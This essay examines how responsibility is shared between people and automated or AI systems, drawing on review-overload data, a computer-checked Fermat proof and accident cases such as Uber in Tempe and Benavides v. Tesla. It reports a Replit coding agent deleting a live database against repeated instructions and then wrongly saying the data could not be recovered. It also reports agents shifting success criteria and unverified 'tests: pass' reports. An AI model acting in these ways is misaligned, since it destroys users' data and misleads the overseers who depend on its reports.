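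The operator's share of zero would be a poor excuse for not calling if he had reason to suspect that the container was full. Without such a reason, nobody could expect him to call about each of the roughly 144 alerts a day. A display showing when each container was last filled would have solved the problem without a call, so whoever designed the control screen may be more responsible than the operator.

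### Judging one decision

Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that the average share cannot be calculated for a single past event, because one event does not show the probabilities behind it. Instead, they propose measuring how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and how reasonable the decision was given everything she knew.

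Douer and Meyer's example can be applied to an inspector checking parts, one in five of which is defective. The machine flags a part. Given only the flag, the chance that the part is defective is 72%. The inspector's own measurement strongly suggests that it is sound, and given only that measurement, the chance would be 1%. Given both, it is 8%. She releases the part, and it turns out to be defective. By Douer and Meyer's measures, she contributed 79% of the information and her decision was entirely reasonable, so she had most of the influence over a bad result without doing anything wrong.

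This separates influence from fault much better than the average does, but the measure of reasonableness has problems. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that it is nearly always close to 0 or 1. It also depends on the units. In the example, holding the part would score almost zero, but it would score 0.2 if the same gains and losses were counted in tens of points instead of single points. A more serious problem for judging blame is that the measure is based only on the information the inspector had. If she had simply followed the machine without looking at the part, her decision could still count as fully reasonable, even though her blame depends on why she did not look.

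Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to methods that blame people more only because they contributed more. They consider systems that decide easy cases themselves and flag uncertain ones for a person, and ask whether a person working alone would have avoided the harm. If so, they hold the AI and whoever designed the flagging rule responsible. This usefully directs investigators to someone who was not present. But if the system flagged the case and a person working alone would have made the same mistake, they hold the person who decided responsible. That is hard to reconcile with the control condition for blame, since that person may have been unable to do better.

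So a small average share does not excuse someone who could have stopped the harm in a particular case. Suppose the inspector, whose share is now 4%, sees a crack in a part that the machine recommends releasing. She has the time and authority to hold it, but releases it because she wants to go home. She had control and knowledge, so her record on the previous 10,000 parts does not excuse her. If the crack had instead been inside the metal and she had no instrument that could find it, she would not be to blame, even if her average share were 90%.

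Ordinary people seem to assign blame in a similar way. In three studies with 628 participants, *Who's to Blame?* by Meier, Wylie and Laham found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. A court that divides fault into percentages is also judging conduct, so its figures are not comparable with Douer and Meyer's.

The average share is more useful to the person who designs the inspector's job. If the share falls from 35% to 4% in a year, the machine may have improved, or she may have stopped looking. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, can help her manager find out which. If she misses them because she has four seconds for each part, the manager knows that her signature adds almost nothing, and from then on shares responsibility for what she lets through.

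## What happens when systems act faster than people can check

An inspector with four seconds for each part cannot do her job well, however careful she is. Coding agents can put a reviewer in the same position, because one engineer can run several at once. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The estimates come from AI judges and are only an upper bound on the time saved, but they suggest how much work can now reach a reviewer in a day.

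Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that beyond a certain volume of decisions, nobody can be responsible for individual approvals. They compare G, the number of decisions needing approval that agents generate in a given time, with H, the verification capacity, which is the number of decisions a person can understand and check in the same time.

### One reviewer and 60 changes

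In their terms, a person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises her as the one who made it, whether or not she understands it. She has capacity if, in the time available, she can work out what the decision does and how it could fail, well enough to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity. This differs from Matthias's responsibility gap because the agent's work may be perfectly understandable to anyone who has a few hours to study it.

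Romanchuk and Bondar list five conditions:

- Agents can generate decisions faster than any fixed human capacity.
- Each approval requires a formal human act, such as a sign-off.
- Nobody owns a whole batch of decisions.
- The organisation favours speed over careful checking.
- The organisation assigns authority decision by decision.

The argument applies only to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, such as deploying software or making a payment. Apart from the agents' speed, all the argument's conditions are choices that a company could change.

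Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes a day and needs 30 minutes to check a change properly. She can verify 12 changes. The agents produce 60, which leaves her 6 minutes for each. Three of the 60 are faulty, and a full check always finds the fault. If she fully checks 12 chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one faulty change is:

1 − (48 × 47 × 46) / (60 × 59 × 58) = 0.49

On average, 2.4 of the 3 faulty changes get through each day. If she approves the other 48 unread, her name will still appear beside all 60 in the log.

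The reviewer could instead spend six minutes on every change. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that below some minimum time she cannot understand a change, so her approval rests on signals such as passed tests. They express this threshold as G > τH, where τ depends on the complexity of the changes, the reviewer's expertise and her tools. They also insist that she loses the ability to understand changes suddenly rather than gradually.

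They give no evidence for such a sharp break, and the best way for her to spend her day depends on whether it exists. If she can find more than one in five faults by spending six minutes on each change, she will catch more by looking briefly at every change than by fully checking 12. Six minutes may be enough to notice that an agent has deleted a test, but not to find an error in how the program calculates tax.

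Romanchuk and Bondar took no measurements, and they say their argument doesn't need any, because agents could in principle exceed the threshold, whatever it is. That is true, but a company can't learn from it whether its own agents already have. Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Five reviewers could check all 60 changes, but if the company doubled the number of agents, it would need ten.

The definition also considers only people with authority over each change, so it leaves out the manager who assigned one reviewer to 60 changes a day. He had authority over the workload and could have calculated how little time the reviewer would have for each change. Even if nobody understood change number 43, the manager can explain why nobody had time to understand it.

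### Whether more tests make it worse

Companies often respond to faults by adding automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that once reviewers are overloaded, adding tests leads them to approve code they understand less well. Checking test results takes seconds and reading the code takes much longer, so a reviewer under pressure relies on the results. Over time she becomes less familiar with the code and can review less of it in the same hours.

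The ticks show only that the program builds and passes the existing tests, not that those tests are sufficient or that the change does what anyone wanted. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a worse arrangement, in which software looks for the words "tests: pass" in an agent's report and treats them as proof that somebody ran the tests. After an accident, the reviewer refers investigators to test results that may be based only on the agent's own report.

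The tests may still make the product better. Suppose they catch two of the three faulty changes before the reviewer sees them. If she then trusts the tests completely and reads nothing, one faulty change gets through each day, compared with 2.4 when she had no tests and fully checked 12 changes. The result would be worse than before only if the tests caught fewer than one fault in five. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that some automatic checks easily do better than that.

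Romanchuk and Bondar's claim is about responsibility, though, not the number of faults. A company could ship better software that fewer of its staff understand. The remaining faults would then be the ones its tests are worst at finding, and hardly anyone would be looking for them.

### What happened to review as the volume rose

The best data come from a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 changes there between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

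| | Before the target | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of changes | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

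The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The model would predict this if people could examine only a fixed number of changes and approved the rest unexamined. The share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, and since the total number of changes tripled, the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

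The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. If checking time grew in proportion, the reviewer in the example could verify only about seven changes a day instead of 12. A company that counts only the number of changes will underestimate the reviewer's workload.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss many defects and incidents, and damage that builds slowly might not show up within the study period. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

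Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, analysed data from 22,000 developers for *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), comparing the quarters in which each team used AI least and most. Median review time rose fivefold, and changes merged into the shared code without any review rose by 31.3%. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, and incidents per change more than tripled. These results fit Harvey's summary of the research programme's year in *DORA 2025* (2025), which says that AI increases output but often reduces stability.

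Faros reported only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so any that stayed flat would be missing. Some of the extra bugs reflect extra code, since Faros found that bugs per change rose 28%. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the changes on their own, so the figures mostly describe people working with AI tools. Incidents still rose enough that a company should track its own. He and colleagues could not track incidents with their data.

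Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 84% of agent-written changes in popular public software projects had either no recorded review or a review only by other agents. They caution that a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so a person may have checked some of these changes.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend to the one the model predicts. Among agent-written changes that projects accepted, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the level for human-written changes. However, in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had set the agent to work, while the equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets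 more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

For most purposes, that developer should not count as a second reader, even if they read every line, because they wrote the request and a second reader is useful partly for questioning it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) suggests that work shared between a person and an AI system often gets no second reader. In the open-source projects it covers, 79% of such changes that were accepted had no outside review or comment, while changes by AI alone received more attention.

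Agents' code may also take longer to check. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so the extra time at the company they studied may have come from queues or closer reading.

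Overload seems to be common, but teams respond to it differently. Agarwal and colleagues used 3,100 blog posts and discussion threads to develop a theory that AI's effect on code review depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. Their sources are opinions, some from vendors, so the theory still needs testing. But the fall in unreviewed changes suggests that more agents don't always mean less human review.

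### Moving the checking earlier

In the model, nearly all the human understanding happens at the moment of approval, but the developers Park and colleagues observed did much of their thinking before the agent started. The researchers also analysed 102 discussion threads, in which developers described writing down what the agent should not do, which files it could touch, and when it should stop. One recommended an end condition such as a particular test passing with nothing changed outside a named file.

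This could help the overloaded reviewer. If her 60 changes come from 10 plans and she spends 20 minutes on each plan, she will know what all 60 changes are for and have 160 minutes left, enough to check five changes fully. A program can confirm that the agent kept to the permitted files in every change.

She still does not know whether the agents followed the plans in other respects. Developers complained that agents changed the success criteria as they worked or added things nobody had asked for. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed said that a plan could not capture all of his or her intent, and that the gaps showed only at review.

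Some developers had agents from several AI companies review the code, thinking each would miss different problems. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. One developer periodically rewrote a risky function without AI, "just to keep the map in my head". This is a small but direct remedy for the loss of capacity that Romanchuk and Bondar describe.

Better planning can also make the overload worse. Park and colleagues observed one developer who watched YouTube while an agent worked alone, and another who planned and started more work. Developers in the threads said good plans let agents run for days and gave the developers time to manage other agents. If a team uses all the time it saves to start more agents, G rises along with H. Park and colleagues did not measure which of these practices reduce faults, so a company adopting them should count its own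 faults.

### When a computer can check the work

The volume of work hardly matters when a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that makes this checking possible.

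Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, an article published by Anthropic, that one researcher worked with dozens of agents, which wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. That is almost 14 lines a second, day and night. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read them all.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has funding to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem himself, compiled the code and ran a separate checking tool on it. In *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, he reports that "it checks out".

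A person must still answer for whether the agents proved the right statement, because Lean cannot check that a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. If someone had added the condition that c is smaller than a, Lean would have accepted a proof of a trivial claim, since aⁿ alone would then exceed cⁿ. The final statement is only a few lines long, short enough for a person to check. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reports that the statement matches the version in Lean's mathematics library and that the proof relies only on Lean's standard axioms, the assumptions built into the system.

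Asher also used AI agents to compare some of the intermediate results with the original papers, and found that they often differed. For example, the papers define a "modular" elliptic curve by its geometry, while the Lean code requires certain sequences of numbers to match. This does not weaken the final theorem, because its statement does not involve such curves. But a mathematician who wanted to reuse the intermediate result would first have to show that the two definitions agree, and would be at fault for assuming it.

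Anthropic later repeated the work with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the earlier one. People had still supplied the 60 statements to prove, the definitions in those statements and 47 results from that earlier proof, so most of the human judgement came before the run. A grader checked each proof the agents submitted.

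Lean checked the proof but not the agents' conduct while they wrote it. In earlier trials with 100 agents on one shared machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. For the 1,000-agent run, it put each agent in a separate environment without internet access, and an automatic classifier checked every command before it ran. Whoever chose these limits would be accountable for them if an agent did damage, even if its proof was correct.

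The case shows that Romanchuk and Bondar are too strict when they say that confirming a signal without examining the work is never meaningful verification. No single person understands all 13 million lines, but someone who has read the statement and knows what Lean checks can reasonably take responsibility for saying that the theorem is proved. A tick deserves trust to the extent that the check behind it rules out errors, and Lean's check rules out nearly all of them. It does not give people an understanding of the proof, and Buzzard still plans to create a document that helps them explore the modern proof.

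### Why most industrial work has no such checker

Few industrial tasks can be stated as briefly and completely as Fermat's Last Theorem. "The arm never drops a carton" sounds precise, but proving it would require a mathematical description of the film, the suction cup, the air pressure and the wear on the seals. The proof would hold only for cartons that fit the description. After the supplier switched to a glossier film, the proof would still be valid, but it would no longer cover the cartons in use, and the arm could still drop one on the driver's foot.

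Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that the control software never commands a speed above 250 mm/s. These proofs are useful, but they don't cover a failed brake or a sensor fitted backwards.

Software is closer to mathematics, but a company rarely writes down everything it wants from a program. Whether an online shop works properly, for example, depends largely on customers' expectations, tax rules and other firms' systems. Ordinary tests also cover only some possible cases. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years.

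A company can still turn some of its requirements into rules that a computer enforces every time. In the case of the deleted backups, a rule could have blocked any deletion that left the database without a working backup. Enforcing it would have taken no reviewer's time, but someone would have had to think of it before the agent freed the disk space. The person who writes such rules is responsible for them, much as the researcher is responsible for the statement of the theorem, and also has to revise them when the packaging, the software or the law changes.

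## Who was held responsible after accidents and failures

After an accident, the person who was watching the machine is usually easier to find than the people who wrote its rules. Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this person often takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent. She calls this a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

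### Two accidents and a counterexample

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped water flowing through part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one of the main tanks, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

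Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the plant and called for better control room design, but it wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. The operators could have prevented most of the damage by leaving the pumps on, but their instruments gave them a reason not to. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

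Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Lowering the nose would have ended the stall, and Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to do so.

But the cockpit design made the pilots' job harder. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose rose extremely high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose brought the readings back into range and set the warning off again, which made the correct action seem like a mistake. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, but Airbus had already recognised the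 icing problem and begun replacing the sensors. This plane still had the old ones.

Elish traces part of the blame placed on pilots to the rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers how well the pilot and autopilot work together, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

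The two accidents support different claims. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information they needed, while the Air France pilots had the information they needed but were likely to misuse it because of poor preparation and a confusing cockpit. Elish calls both groups moral crumple zones, which extends the term to people who could have prevented the harm. Such people may deserve some of the blame, which leaves the question of who else should have shared it.

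Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software faults gave patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. She notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Patients' reports of pain were also the technician's only sign that the machine had malfunctioned. In her view, operators are most at risk of unfair blame right after a widely reported accident, when it looks as though they could have stepped in.

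Elish writes about public perceptions of responsibility, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She thinks these perceptions influence official reports and the law, however. A company can pay compensation while the public still blames its employee, so compensation alone doesn't refute her argument.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, alone in the car, had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds:

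| Seconds before impact | Car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, which brings Herzberg into an attentive driver's normal view | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an imminent collision and holds back its brakes for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back its brakes | Looks up |
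| 0.2 | Does not brake hard, because braking can no longer prevent the collision | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The software changed its classification of Herzberg several times and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers for that. The one-second delay was meant to prevent braking after false alarms and to give the driver time to take over.

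An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

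Uber had removed several safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research organisation re-enacted the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, even though Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the footage of Vasquez.

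The safety board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The board does not assign legal blame. It pointed out that people are consistently bad at monitoring automation for failures, which makes relying on one unsupervised person look like a serious design fault.

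The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county to decide whether to bring charges. Polk (2019), the second county's attorney, concluded in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. The case against Vasquez went back to the first office, which charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses, but did not set an amount. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

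Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". That is a fair reason to convict Vasquez, who chose to look away and could have prevented the death, but it doesn't explain why no individual had to answer in court for removing the second driver, or for software that held back the brakes and required her to step in.

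The Uber case fits Elish's account of how blame is distributed better than it fits her claim about limited control. The early coverage also followed the pattern she describes. Within about a week, before any investigation had finished, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver was also looking for his phone, but a jury punished the manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which helps to steer and control speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

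According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which four business groups filed in support of Tesla, McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible (Insurance Journal, 2026) and McGee primarily responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation against Tesla, which implies a total loss of about $129 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million. McGee had already settled with Angulo and Benavides's estate.

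The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three things:

- Geofencing, which would have stopped Autopilot from working on a road like that one.
- A camera to check that the driver was paying attention.
- Automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The business groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019, that drivers didn't expect them, and that the braking feature could make a car brake for hazards that aren't there. They also say the plaintiffs identified no car of the time that would have prevented the crash. Their objection is stronger for the braking than for the other two features, which were rare but available. General Motors had been selling a driver-assistance system with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways since 2017. It is less clear whether those two features would have stopped a driver who was pressing the accelerator.

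Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

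The verdict fits poorly with a simple version of Elish's thesis. The jury gave the driver about two-thirds of the fault, which seems reasonable for someone who stopped watching the road, but it also held the company responsible for how it had designed the driver's role. Elish quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, warning in 2015 that drivers could not yet "abdicate responsibility". The jury evidently thought that a warning to stay alert was not enough to clear Tesla of responsibility. If the appeals court reverses the judgment, however, the case will look much more like the ones Elish describes.

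### Workers killed by factory machines

In two well-known American cases, a company was held legally responsible for a factory accident. The victim is often an obvious person to blame, because such accidents often involve someone who enters a machine's working area to fix a problem.

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts that an automated retrieval system was supposed to deliver. One of the system's vehicles struck and killed him. His family sued the system's manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, arguing that the machine lacked adequate safety measures, such as a warning sound when it approached. In 1983, a jury awarded the family $10 million. Williams was doing his job when he entered the rack, and the manufacturer was better placed than he was to prevent the collision.

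Regina Elsea was a 20-year-old worker at Ajin USA, a car parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. In June 2016, a fault stopped her production line, and she and several colleagues entered a robot cell to clear it. The machinery restarted and crushed her. Before entering a cell, workers are supposed to cut the power and lock it off so that the robot cannot move, a procedure known as lockout, but nobody had done so.

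US safety law requires the employer to make sure that lockout happens, although an investigator who looked only at the last few minutes might have blamed Elsea and her colleagues. Ajin pleaded guilty in 2020 to wilfully breaking the lockout rules. A court fined it $500,000, ordered it to pay $1 million in restitution and put it on probation for three years. The company was convicted, so no site manager had to answer personally for the crime, and the criminal case did not involve the robot's manufacturer or integrator.

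Neither accident is a strong test for modern AI, because the machines followed fixed instructions and the dangers were familiar. One was a moving vehicle with nothing to warn people of its approach, and the other was a powered robot with people inside its fence. The duty to keep people away from moving machinery would still be the same with an adaptive robot.

### Agents that delete things

Software agents have mostly caused harm by destroying data. No court has had to divide the fault in the two best-known cases, so the public accounts come from the companies, their customers and journalists.

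In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Although he had repeatedly told it not to make changes without his permission, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

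Lemkin blamed Replit for selling a product that could ignore such an instruction, while some programmers blamed him for letting an experimental agent near live data. Replit publicly took the blame. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin lost little beyond time. He could have kept his own backup, but the product's design gave him little else to rely on except written instructions. Replit could have prevented the deletion by denying the agent permission to make it.

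Amazon responded very differently to reports about its coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, in December 2025. Employees told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

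Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said an engineer had broader permissions than expected, that the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. It also said the interruption affected only the service customers use to track their costs, and only in one region.

These accounts agree more than they seem to. An agent can choose a destructive step, and an engineer's permissions can let it carry that step out. They disagree about which of the two to call the cause. By Porter and colleagues' test, both could be causes, and so could the decision to give engineers such an agent without first checking what their permissions would let it delete.

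"User error" fits Elish's pattern closely, because it blames a person rather than the technology. It also suits a company that sells Kiro to other businesses. The employees may have had motives too, since some resented pressure to use the tool. But Amazon did not publicly name the engineer, and nobody outside the company knows whether it disciplined anyone. It also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests it did not think better behaviour by one engineer would be enough.

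### Explaining decisions that a machine made

Most people who work with AI will never be involved in a fatal crash or a large outage, but some still have to answer for its decisions in ordinary conversations. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where a system directed the work or its recommendation was the default.

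The doctors made the final decision and could disagree with the AI. The finance workers were in a much weaker position because an automated system approved or refused loans, and a banker then had to explain the result to the customer. One said that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." Another described two customers in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could tell the other was that he didn't know why and was sorry.

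Some bankers also thought the system overlooked important facts, such as that a bankruptcy had followed a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. They had few ways to add this information or change the result. Lee and colleagues call the banker an "explainer-of-record". They call the wider problem accountability-authority asymmetry, which means that a worker remains accountable for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the AI.

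Workers in the third group faced pressure to comply with the system. A recruiting director could reject the AI's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Someone made visits to check whether café staff were following the system that assigned them to stations. Like the control-room operator in the Israeli cheese factory, workers in this position may face criticism whether they obey the system or question it.

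These interviews extend Elish's idea to jobs where there has been no accident. But the finance workers described embarrassment and frustrated customers, and no published account shows an employer punishing someone for the AI's decision. It was unfair of the bank to make these workers the people customers asked for an explanation without giving them the knowledge that answerability requires, even if nobody blamed them for the refusal.

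The researchers recruited sixteen people through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, so the study can show that this happens but not how common it is. They also counted rule-based software as AI, so the bankers' difficulty may come more from the bank's secrecy than from machine learning. A bank could reduce that difficulty without changing the system's authority by telling staff which factors led to a refusal and what the customer could change. Letting staff send unusual cases back for review would also give them some authority.

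### How people divide blame in experiments

If onlookers naturally blamed the nearest human, experiments ought to show it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that it depends on what the AI decided for itself. They gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate how much the AI and its user were to blame, each on a separate scale from 0 to 100. About 160 people took part in the main comparison:

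| What happened in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI more when it chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The user's blame score barely changed, and stayed close to 50 even when the user had asked for neither the money nor the hacking. Some people apparently think that whoever uses an AI system is partly to blame for whatever it does.

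In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the person did only what the AI had done in the original story. So people may excuse a user whose AI misbehaves and still judge a human more strictly than an AI for the same act.

When the story mentioned the developer, participants considered the developer an important cause and assigned less causal responsibility to the user, but not to the AI. If the effect carries over to real accidents, people would hold an employee more responsible after reading a company's public statement that mentions only the employee and the machine than after reading one that also mentions who built the machine.

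Earlier studies, which Carro and Lagnado review, had mixed results. In research on autonomous vehicles, people blamed the systems more than the humans. In a farming scenario, they blamed a robot less than a human or a company that had made the same decision, and in healthcare the difference was small. Meier, Wylie and Laham found that people blame whichever party broke a norm, which could explain some of this variation, because drivers, farmers and doctors follow different norms.

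None of this directly tests the moral crumple zone. The user in the hacking story gave an order and had no duty to watch, unlike Vasquez or a shift supervisor. Participants also knew exactly who had done what. Elish's claim is about the days after an accident, when the public may have a video of the driver looking down but no record of the meeting where a manager decided to remove the second driver. A better experiment would show participants that video first and the company's decisions later, and measure whether the driver's share of the blame then fell.

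### Why the outcomes differ

Who is held responsible seems to depend at least as much on the kind of proceeding as on the facts. Vasquez and McGee made much the same mistake. In Tempe, prosecutors were looking for a crime, and one person's distraction was easier to prove than a fault spread across a company's decisions. In Florida, the injured man and the dead woman's family wanted damages, so they had good reason to pursue a company that could pay. Herzberg's family also got its settlement from Uber, so the company paid at least part of the compensation in that case even though the employee was the one convicted. The Ajin case shows that prosecutors can win a conviction against a company when a rule clearly puts the duty on the employer.

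Elish's idea is a useful warning about who gets examined first, but a poor predictor of who pays. Companies paid in Tempe and in both factory cases, and a jury ordered Tesla to pay as well.

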